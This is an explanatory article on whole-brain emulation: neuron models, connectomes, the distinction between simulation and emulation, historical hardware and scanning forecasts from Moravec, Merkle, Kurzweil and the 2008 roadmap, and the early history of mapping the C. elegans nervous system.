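# Emulating living organisms and brains in a computer: what has been achieved and how the early forecasts fared

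## What copying an organism in software means

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to copy a brain into a computer program, neuron by neuron, so that the program behaves as the brain would and for the same reasons. Researchers have applied the same approach, copying the parts and running them, to a bacterium, a millimetre-long roundworm and the fruit fly, and have started on parts of the mouse brain. Most of them want to learn how perception and memory arise from circuits, or to test treatments on a model first. Some hope for much more, even that a person's mind could continue in a computer. People have been predicting dates for these goals for about forty years, and many of those dates have passed.

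The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It covers five organisms, from the worm to the human, and is probably the closest thing the field has to a common reference. It also defines "simulation", "emulation" and "whole brain", terms researchers and journalists use very loosely. Understanding those definitions requires a little neuroscience.

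### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest the inside sits roughly 70 millivolts below the outside. Other neurons push this voltage up or down, and if it climbs past a threshold, around −50 millivolts in many cells, the neuron fires a spike: a pulse of about a millisecond that runs down the cell's output fibre, the axon. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger push produces more spikes and not bigger ones. (Some neurons never spike and pass on smoothly varying voltages instead. This is common in very small animals.)

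The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons. An arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide and opens channels in the receiving cell. The synapse is excitatory if these channels raise the cell's voltage, and inhibitory if they lower it or hold it down. Some neurons are also connected directly by gap junctions, pores about 2 nanometres across that let current flow between cells without a transmitter.

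A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. You can picture it as a table with a row for each sending neuron, a column for each receiving neuron, and a count of synapses where the row and column meet. The table grows quickly with the number of neurons. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives round figures of 300 neurons for the worm, 140,000 for the adult fruit fly, 70 million for the mouse and 86 billion for a human.

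The table leaves out two important features of a living brain. The first is neuromodulators, such as dopamine and the many small proteins called neuropeptides, which spread through the tissue and change how neurons respond, including neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. The second is plasticity, the changes in connections with experience that are the basis of learning. These changes range from adjustments at single synapses within minutes to the growth of new branches over days or weeks. A connectome records one animal's connections only as they were when its brain was preserved.

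### Recording, mapping and running

Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three tasks: recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model built from both.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals with calcium imaging or electrodes. In calcium imaging, they give neurons a protein that glows when calcium flows in after a spike, and film the glow through a microscope. This can capture about a million cells at once in the mouse cortex, but typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of a busy neuron. Electrodes record individual spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. The nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in the larval zebrafish and about half of the worm's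 neurons.

A recording shows which neurons are active together, but not which ones cause the others to fire. To find that out, experimenters have to change the activity of some neurons and watch how the rest of the circuit responds. In optogenetics, they do this by making chosen neurons produce light-sensitive channels, so that a flash of light switches those neurons on or off.

Researchers map a brain after death because the process destroys it. Electron microscopy uses a beam of electrons to image slices of tissue some tens of nanometres thick, in enough detail to show single synapses. An ordinary light microscope cannot do this because it blurs anything much under 250 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. The slow part is correcting the tracing errors, which people do by hand. The cost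 has still dropped, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent zebrafish work. These maps leave out much of the brain's chemistry, because electron microscopy reveals very little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors respond to it, or which ion channels are in the membrane.

To run the model, a programmer gives each neuron an equation, links the equations according to the connectome, and has a computer calculate the whole network's activity in small time steps. The two broad ways to check the result are to compare the model's activity with recordings not used to build it, or to connect the model to a simulated body and see whether the body behaves like the animal.

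Recordings are therefore used both to set the values that a wiring map lacks and to test the finished model. Ideally they come from the same individual whose brain is imaged with an electron microscope, but such paired datasets are very rare. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), accordingly names experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

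### How a model neuron works

Modellers can choose from a ladder of neuron models, with more biology and more computation on each rung. At the bottom are units like those in ordinary artificial neural networks, which have no spikes, only a number that stands for how active the cell is. One rung up is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the entire cell as a single point with a single voltage V:

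τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

The left side is how fast the voltage V changes, multiplied by a time constant τ that sets how quickly the cell responds. On the right, −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest more strongly the further the voltage is from it. R · I is the push from the incoming current I across the membrane's resistance R. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the modeller adds a rule that whenever V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets V to V_rest.

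For example, the neuron might rest at −70 millivolts and fire at −50, with τ at 10 milliseconds, R at 100 megaohms and a steady current I of 0.3 nanoamperes, so R · I is 30 millivolts. The computer advances in one-millisecond steps, and in each step the voltage changes by a tenth of the equation's right-hand side.

- At the start V is −70, the leak is zero and the push is 30. The voltage rises by 3, to −67.
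- Now the leak is −3, which leaves a net push of 27. The voltage rises by 2.7, to −64.3.
- The leak is −5.7, the net push 24.3, and the voltage gets to about −61.9.

The steps keep shrinking as the leak grows. After ten milliseconds V is about −50.5, and the eleventh step takes it to −49.4, past the threshold. The neuron spikes, resets and starts again. Solving the equation exactly gives the same answer. The time between spikes is τ · ln(D / (D − 20)), where D is the push in millivolts and 20 is the distance from rest to threshold. For D = 30, this is just under 11 milliseconds, or about 91 spikes a second. If the current is halved, D is 15, and the neuron never fires because the voltage levels off at −55.

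In a network, most of the current comes from other neurons. Each incoming spike adds a brief pulse of current whose size is the weight of that connection, positive for an excitatory synapse and negative for an inhibitory one. Modellers often make the weight proportional to the number of synapses between the two cells, which they take from the connectome.

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied the giant nerve fibre of the squid, published a model whose equations produce the spike without a built-in threshold or reset. Besides the leak, it has separate sodium and potassium currents, which flow through channels that open and close at rates set by the voltage. A small rise in voltage opens some sodium channels, the inflow raises the voltage further, more channels open, and the voltage shoots up. Then the sodium channels shut, the slower potassium channels open, and the voltage drops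 again. The modeller has to track three changing quantities besides the voltage and supply many constants, which ought to be measured in the particular kind of cell being modelled but usually haven't been.

Both models can still treat the neuron as a point. Real neurons have branches called dendrites, which receive input and do some processing before anything reaches the cell body. Multi-compartment models therefore divide the neuron into short connected sections, each with its own voltage. Researchers are still studying how much a point neuron loses by comparison. Aizenbud, Yoeli, Beniaguev and colleagues (2026) published a set of trained networks, *FCI neuron TCNs*, that give one way to measure this. For each of 24 detailed neuron models, they trained an artificial network of fixed size to predict the neuron's spikes from its synaptic input. The worse the predictions, the more complex they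 consider the neuron. Their index is 0 if the predictions reach 0.999 on a standard accuracy measure (where 1 is perfect) and 1 if they reach only 0.9. They found that the shape of the dendrites, which a point neuron leaves out, and the nonlinear response of the synapses both make human cortical neurons more complex by this measure.

Computers can handle the extra computation for small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second, a range that covers both point neurons and neurons with five compartments. Setting the constants is harder, because every added mechanism brings some that no one has measured. A modeller who guesses them may well end up with a less accurate model than the simple one.

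### Three neurons and one changed synapse

A toy animal with three neurons shows how much depends on numbers that are not in the wiring. A touch sensor, A, connects to a relay, B, which connects to a motor neuron, C, that drives a swimming muscle. All three follow the integrate-and-fire equation with the constants used above. C also gets a steady background input of 25 millivolts, so it fires by itself about 62 times a second and the animal swims at an even pace. A and B stay silent until something touches the animal.

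Suppose that B's synapses add 10 millivolts to the push on C while B fires. A touch then raises the total to 35 millivolts, C speeds up to about 118 spikes a second, and the animal darts away. If the connection from B to C were inhibitory instead of excitatory and everything else stayed the same, a touch would lower the total to 15 millivolts. C needs 20 to fire, so it would stop firing and the animal would freeze.

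The two animals have the same connectome. A modeller could try to infer the sign from B's neurotransmitter, if someone has identified it. This works fairly often, but the same transmitter can excite through one receptor and inhibit through another. The connectome also leaves out other numbers, such as C's background push. If that push is reduced from 25 to 15 millivolts, the excitatory animal stays still until touched, and the inhibitory one never moves.

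Recording from all three neurons would not settle the matter while nothing touches the animal, because A and B are silent and C fires 62 times a second whichever sign the synapse has. An optogenetic flash on B would reveal the sign in a fraction of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the same difficulty at full scale. Different circuits can generate the same activity, so many sets of parameters remain consistent with even very long passive recordings, even when the connectome is known. This is the main reason they want perturbation experiments as well as larger recordings.

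### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their central terms, "simulation" and "emulation", from the 2008 roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original when it starts from the same conditions and gets the same inputs, however it works internally. An emulation also reproduces the chain of causes that leads to those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail.

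The roadmap has a formal version, which is short enough to give. Let the original have an internal state x that changes by a rule f, and let a second rule g turn the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A software copy of an organism has its own internal state, a rule for updating that state and a rule for producing outputs. It simulates the organism if, given the same series of inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the organism's. It emulates the organism if, in addition, its states can be matched one to one with the organism's and, under that matching, both update their states by the same rule.

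A copy can't be expected to behave exactly like the original, because two copies of a chaotic system that start in almost the same state drift apart, and even three neurons can be chaotic. The roadmap therefore suggests a softer test, which requires the copy's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in a real brain, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

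A simulation of the three-neuron animal could be one line of code: if touched, dart. This matches the healthy animal's behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that an animal whose relay neuron has died will still dart, because the code has no relay neuron to remove. A model that includes all three neurons gives the right answer, even though nobody planned for that case. With B gone, the signal from the touch never reaches C, and the animal swims on at its usual pace.

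Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the same point with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce convincing new entries with the writer's style and opinions. By their definition, this is a simulation. A diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same text, so training on it cannot determine which brain did. They expect the model to differ from an emulation when someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. The language model would most likely make up something plausible, while an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one.

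Even the team that wrote the report does not use the word "simulation" consistently. Its project lead, Schons, calls today's large language models very successful simulations of brains in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. In an essay for the same project, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not brain simulators because their architecture is nothing like a brain's, and compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird. The guide's usage fits the report's definition better, at least for the outputs a language model matches, because a simulation can have any inner workings.

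An emulation is defined relative to a chosen level of detail. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces the bits in memory and what the processor does to them, but ignores the electrical behaviour of the transistors. A network of integrate-and-fire neurons might likewise emulate a brain at the level of spikes and ignore its ion channels. Whether that level is detailed enough for a given purpose has to be tested empirically. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe relevant processes that range from molecular interactions to electric fields across the whole brain, and from less than a millisecond to years. They see no fundamental reason why a computer could not hold enough of this detail to behave indistinguishably from a particular person's brain, though this does not establish how much is enough.

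### Structural and functional models

People build brain models in two ways. For a structural model, the modeller copies the neurons and their connections, gives them equations and runs them. A functional model is a flexible program, often an artificial neural network, that the modeller adjusts until it reproduces recorded activity or behaviour. Many people call this functional emulation, but on the strict definition it is simulation, because the fitted program need not contain the causal mechanisms that produce the activity or behaviour in the brain.

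A model can be structural without being an emulation, because "structural" describes how somebody built the model and "emulation" describes whether the result has the right causes inside it. If a modeller copies the three-neuron animal's wiring exactly but guesses the wrong sign for B, the result is a structural model but not an emulation. It is also a poor simulation, because the simulated animal darts when the real one freezes. A functional model fitted to hours of data from the untouched animal would do better on that data, predicting C's steady 62 spikes a second perfectly, but it would have no basis for predicting how the animal responds to touch.

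Structural models tend to fail where the map lacks information, while functional models tend to fail under conditions the recordings didn't cover. Many models combine the two approaches, taking the wiring from a connectome and fitting the unknown connection strengths to recordings. A useful test of these combined models is to run them under conditions they weren't fitted to, above all by switching the same neurons on or off in the model and the animal and comparing the results.

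### How much counts as a whole brain

"Whole brain" has no standard meaning either. Zanichelli and colleagues apply the term to models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the brain they copy, but on the report's website they require 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A well-known fruit fly model has about 127,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

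Zanichelli and colleagues place the inside of a model on seven scales, only one of which is size. Each scale runs from pure simulation to full emulation. They use the term *minimal brain emulation* for the least they would accept as an emulation of any kind, and the website explains what that requires.

| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | Minimal brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or invented | Complete, verified connectome | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
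| Neurons covered | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all neurons of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Some diversity of types |
| Neuron model | No defined neuron | Several compartments | Point neurons or better |
| Timing | No time steps | Microseconds or faster | Timescale of spikes |
| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Growth and pruning of connections | Not on the list |
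| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | Not on the list |

According to the last two rows, a model with frozen connections and no dopamine can count as a minimal brain emulation, even though it cannot learn anything that lasts. Schons himself prefers a stricter standard. In his guide, he reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models with multi-compartment neurons, non-neuronal cells, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body, and he says that no existing brain model should count as fully accurate. In his essay for Asimov Press, he also lists plasticity and modulators such as hormones among the requirements for any viable emulation. What someone means by an emulated brain therefore depends a fair amount on which of these lists they are using.

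A model's outward behaviour can also be rated on separate scales for how complex it is, how much of an individual's personality it shows, whether it holds up in situations the data doesn't cover, and whether the model learns over seconds, days or years. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them.

They also treat fidelity separately, as a measurement of how closely a model's predictions match the animal. A model can meet the minimum without matching the animal closely. For example, the three-neuron model with the wrong sign has every neuron, exact wiring, point neurons, spike timing and cell types, but one of the cell types is wrong, and a single touch reveals the error.

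## The first dated forecasts and the 2008 roadmap

Copying a brain in finer detail takes more computing. Most early forecasters estimated how many operations per second would match a brain, then used the rate at which computers were getting cheaper to predict the date when somebody could afford a machine that fast. Such a date covers only the hardware. Running a brain on it would also require a map of a brain, and a working model of a generic human brain would still not be an upload of a particular person.

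### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, began making these estimates in the early 1970s, when his computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his numbers changed over the next thirty years. He first compared the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits and estimated the brain's power at about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, while the machines he could use performed a million. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, and he expected a supercomputer with enough power in about 20 years, if people worked on it as hard as the weapons laboratories did on theirs.

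For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he redid the estimate from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers knew fairly well what it does. He refined the method ten years later in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998):

- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges and movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
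- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. A computer would therefore match the retina at a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions a second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain comes to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children* had been ten times lower because he had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

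The robot vision program finds edges in whatever way suits a computer, and nothing in it corresponds to a retinal cell, so on the strict definition it is a simulation. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is the computing power a brain would need if all of it could be replaced with equally efficient code, but for most of the brain nobody knew what that code would be.

Simulating the cells themselves takes far more computation. John Stevens gave an estimate in the April 1985 issue of *Byte*, as quoted in a Physics Forums thread with the same title as Moravec's paper. He wrote that simulating 10 milliseconds of one retinal nerve cell's activity would require solving about 500 nonlinear equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. If it took three minutes, the Cray would be running 18,000 times slower than the cell, and the retina has at least 10 million cells.

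### From operations to a year

Turning 10¹⁴ into a year also requires a starting price and a trend. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec mentions a $1,600 laptop that ran at more than 500 MIPS, or about 0.3 MIPS per dollar. A $1,000 machine running at 100 million MIPS would deliver 100,000 MIPS per dollar, which is about 320,000 times better, or five and a half factors of ten.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) fitted a curve to decades of computer prices and found that the amount of computing a dollar bought grew tenfold every 5.6 years. At that rate, five and a half tenfold increases take about 31 years, which leads to 2030. Moravec gives the same date for a $1,000 machine.

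Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that updating every synapse in a network of spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. If emulation requires this, rather than code as efficient as the vision program, the computer must be 10,000 times faster and the date moves to about 2052. If each neuron also needs many compartments with their own ion channels, the figure rises to 10²² and the date moves to about 2075. All three dates assume the same hardware curve and differ only in the level of detail.

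Forecasts like this are less reliable than they look. A tenfold error shifts the predicted date by less than six years, so a forecaster can be careless with most of the inputs and still get the decade right. But the uncertainty about how much detail to simulate is much larger than tenfold. The estimates of the brain's computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom collected range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second, a spread of about 90 years at 5.6 years per factor of ten.

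John McCarthy, Moravec's own adviser, objected to the whole approach because he thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked ideas, and joked that it was short of two Newtons and three Einsteins. Looking back in 2004, Moravec answered that AI machines had been stuck at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, and that robots began to do things like driving long distances once they had more computing power. This is decent evidence that hardware had been holding robotics back, but not that hardware was the only thing missing. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Moravec expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

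### Merkle's billion-dollar map

In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, concluded that a project costing less than a billion dollars could map the connections of an entire human brain within 10 to 20 years. That put the forecast date between 1999 and 2009.

Merkle wanted to resolve details of 10 nanometres, a tenth of the width he gave for the thinnest nerve fibres. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains about 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes of that width. He proposed to cut the brain into 70,000 slices, each a micron thick and as wide as the whole brain, and to image them with 1,000 electron microscopes over three years. The microscopes would view every slice from about 300 angles so that a computer could reconstruct its interior, as in a medical CT scan. To finish on time, each microscope would have had to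 image a new field of view every 2.4 milliseconds.

The microscopes, at half a million dollars each, would use up half the budget, and the computing would cost far more than the whole of it. Merkle allowed 10,000 operations per cube for analysing the images, which would have cost $340 billion with the chips of the day. But the price of computing was falling at least a hundredfold per decade, so he expected the cost to be $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. His date, too, was based largely on projected improvements in hardware.

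The figure of 10,000 operations was a guess, because nobody had written the software. Merkle's best evidence was that one group had fully automated the tracing of a bed of capillaries, which are much easier to follow than neurons. He also argued that computers would eventually trace neurons because people can do it by eye, but he admitted that he couldn't tell from this whether it would take a few years or a few centuries.

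The finished product would have been a "stick figure" of each neuron, showing its branches, type and synapses. Merkle knew that a running model would also need the electrical behaviour of membranes and synapses and the slower effects of neuropeptides. He hoped chemical stains would reveal much of this, but mostly left the subject out because covering it would have doubled the length of his paper.

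Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* estimated the brain's computing power from its energy use, without relying on anyone's code. Moving a nerve impulse one millimetre along an insulated fibre takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If 10 watts are available for this, the brain can perform at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps a second, and Merkle estimated that a signal crosses about one synapse per millimetre. Multiplying the number of synapses by their firing rate gave 10¹⁶ operations a second, and scaling up from the retina gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ and remarked that the software remained a major challenge.

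### Kurzweil's doublings

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil made dates of this kind famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 1997, $2,000 bought neural-network chips that did about 2 billion such calculations a second, and he assumed that the speed available for that price would double every twelve months. After 23 doublings, in 2020, it would be close to his estimate for the brain.

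Kurzweil's early date depends mostly on the yearly doubling. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the historical data in his book show a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, or a doubling about every two years. At that pace the same 23 doublings would take until about 2043. Kurzweil's reason for the faster rate was his belief that progress in computing was itself speeding up.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and he expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. For uploading a particular person, he allowed 10¹⁹ calculations per second and called the end of the 2030s a conservative date.

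| Forecast | What was supposed to exist | Operations a second | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Brain-scale hardware for a few billion dollars | 10¹² | About 1984 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children* | Brain-scale hardware for $10,000 | 10¹³ | 2020 to 2030 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | Brain-scale hardware for $1,000 | 10¹⁴ | About 2030 |
| Merkle, 1989 | A wiring map of a human brain for under $1 billion | Not a running model | 1999 to 2009 |
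| Kurzweil, 1999 | Brain-scale hardware for about $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | An uploaded person | 10¹⁹ | End of the 2030s |

### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute invited about a dozen people, including Merkle, to a workshop in Oxford to discuss what emulating a human brain would require. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the roadmap based on that workshop. They wanted it to be a "falsifiable design", computer scientist Nick Szabo's term for a proposal that lists its untested assumptions along with experiments that could prove them wrong.

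They split the work into three capabilities. The first is scanning a brain in enough detail. Next comes translating the scan into a software model, which includes tracing the cells, finding the synapses and estimating how strong they are. The last is running the model on a big enough computer, with a simulated body and surroundings. Nobody has to understand how the brain produces thought, on their account, as long as the parts and the rules by which they affect each other are right. (They add that in practice some understanding is necessary to know which data matter.)

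All of this depends on an assumption Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some size don't matter to what happens above it. A games-console emulator can ignore the transistors because computers have this property, but predicting the large movements of a turbulent fluid requires following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like the fluid. Even if brains are like the computer, researchers still have to find the right level of detail to emulate.

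The roadmap describes eleven levels of emulation, from abstract AI programs at the top to quantum physics at the bottom. For levels 3 to 10, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the storage and processing needed and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough of each. They gave two dates for processing, one based on a slow trend from ordinary computers (a tenfold gain every 6.4 years) and the other on a fast trend from supercomputers (every 3.7 years).

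| Level and what the model tracks | Storage, terabytes | Year for storage | Operations a second | Year, slow trend | Year, fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | Already possible | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neurons and their synapses | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Voltages and ion channels in compartments | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
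| 6. Also small molecules and transmitters | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Also proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Each entry is a simple product. At level 5, for example, 10¹⁵ compartments each need 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, which gives 10²² operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom call the numbers "quite debatable" and rely on the fact that a tenfold change in the computing requirement shifts a date by only about five years.

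The fast dates look too early for their stated price of $1 million. They fit a trend that starts at 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, but Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which had just reached that speed, cost about $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom's own formula for supercomputer prices gives dates seven or eight years later, around 2026 for spiking neurons and 2041 for level 5.

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations would have to include elements of level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom's best-known conclusion is that, if level 5 is enough, human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals one to two decades sooner. On the slow trend, a $1 million machine could not run a level 5 emulation until 2068.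 Reaching level 5 before 2050 requires either the fast trend or a billion-dollar budget, which they say brings the slow date forward by about 19 years.

### What the roadmap left undated

"Possible before mid-century" still applies only to computers. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no year for scanning or for translating scans into models. They said the necessary steps that were hardest to forecast included identifying synapses automatically and measuring function from images, because few researchers worked on them and there was no large market to fund them.

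Sandberg and Bostrom also limited what would count as success. Their criteria start with a parts list and a complete scan, followed by a model with brain-like activity such as sleep and waking, one with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and one that is recognisably a particular individual. They list three more: an emulation that could take over a person's social role, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original. They set these three aside as too poorly understood to examine, so their mid-century date is not a forecast of personal survival.

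Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts of emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that slow progress in any of the others could delay emulation.

In the same year, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) tried to include the missing parts. His program generated 100,000 imaginary futures. For each, it randomly drew the level of detail required, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future course for computer prices, a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning would begin, and how long scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

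Among the simulated futures in which brain emulation arrived, half had it before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a further fifth of the futures, computers never became good enough, because Sandberg assumed that their progress would eventually level off. He notes that this assumption is pessimistic, since a rich enough civilisation could buy more machines.

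He then repeated the exercise with a different historical dataset on computer prices. The median moved only five years, to 2059, but the share of futures in which the hardware never sufficed rose from 20% to 51%, and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck. The median year is therefore a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, emulations of smaller animals will give years of warning, but if neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress.

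Sandberg advised treating the results with great caution, since most of the inputs were his own guesses. The neuroscience estimate is the weakest input because he had no comparable project to base it on. He thought it would not be clear which past projects were comparable until the work was far along. All the dates also depend on the assumption that emulation is possible.

### Processing power and memory

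Moravec's forecast of processing power has held up well. In 2008, the Foresight Institute noted that a personal computer roughly matched a tenth of a gram of brain on his scale. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, his figure for a whole 1,500-gram brain. The card reached that speed five years earlier than he forecast, at about twice the price. Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2020 missed, since even this card falls short of his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of nearly 200. The card delivers about 50 billion operations a second per dollar, which is between the 1.6 billion and 400 billion that Sandberg and Bostrom's slow and fast trends imply for 2025.

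Memory did much worse. Moravec's estimate for a brain is 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the card's 32 gigabytes. The roadmap forecast that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory in 2019, or 12.5 cents a gigabyte, but the real price was still a few dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing would be a bigger problem than memory, and in 2014 Sandberg left storage out of his model because he expected it to be sufficient many years earlier. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors.

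### Scanning and the missing parameters

Merkle's date for a human wiring map passed in 2009, and the largest brain anyone has mapped completely at the level of synapses is still a fruit fly's. Electron microscopes could already resolve the detail he needed. But a billion dollars spread over 86 billion neurons is little more than one cent per neuron, and recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. Much of the difference comes from human labour, because people still have to correct the tracing software that Merkle listed in 1989 as "close" to the state of the art. He did warn that forecasts about image analysis are notoriously error-prone, and his advice to begin with something like the nervous system of a fruit fly was sound.

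The values that a wiring map leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse, have turned out to be even harder to determine. Among these forecasts, only Sandberg's random draws include a separate date for learning them. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to deduce them from the scan, but listed whether this could work as one of their main uncertainties. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues call it an unsolved challenge. The 2008 list of capabilities also omits recording activity in living brains, the first of Zanichelli and colleagues' three tasks.

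Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in the roadmap that emulation, if researchers pursued it seriously, would most likely be limited by computing power and the money for large scanning facilities. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. The roundworm was an obvious candidate because biologists had published its complete wiring in 1986, but they also noted that nobody had yet measured in any detail how its tiny neurons behave electrically.

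## The roundworm, from its wiring diagram to today's models, 1986–2026

*Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. Biologists know it better than almost any other animal and have named every one of its neurons. They have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and a model with a few hundred neurons runs easily on a home computer. Yet in 2025 a researcher who works on simulating the worm wrote in *Asterisk* magazine that it was still an open problem after more than 25 years of attempts. Processing power is therefore not the main thing holding emulation back.

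Biologists traditionally count 302 neurons in the hermaphrodite, the self-fertilising sex that most laboratories use. Some count 300 because they don't consider the two CAN cells to be neurons. These cells lie along the worm's excretory canal and have no clear synapses. Many modellers use 279, leaving out the 20 neurons of the pharynx (the worm's feeding pump, which has a nearly separate nervous system) and three cells without synapses, including the CAN pair. Males have about 80 extra neurons, mostly for mating.

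### The 1986 map

John White and his colleagues in Sydney Brenner's research group spent about 15 years on the wiring diagram. They first tried to follow the nerve fibres through the electron microscope images with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory. It couldn't do the job, so they traced the fibres on paper prints with coloured pens. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the finished diagram contains roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions.

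White's team pieced the wiring diagram together from three adult hermaphrodites, one last-stage larva and one adult male, so it doesn't exactly match any single worm. They could combine the animals because worms grow the same neurons in nearly the same places. But Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, judged the published wiring diagrams "neither accurate nor complete" and assembled a consistent one from White's material and new images.

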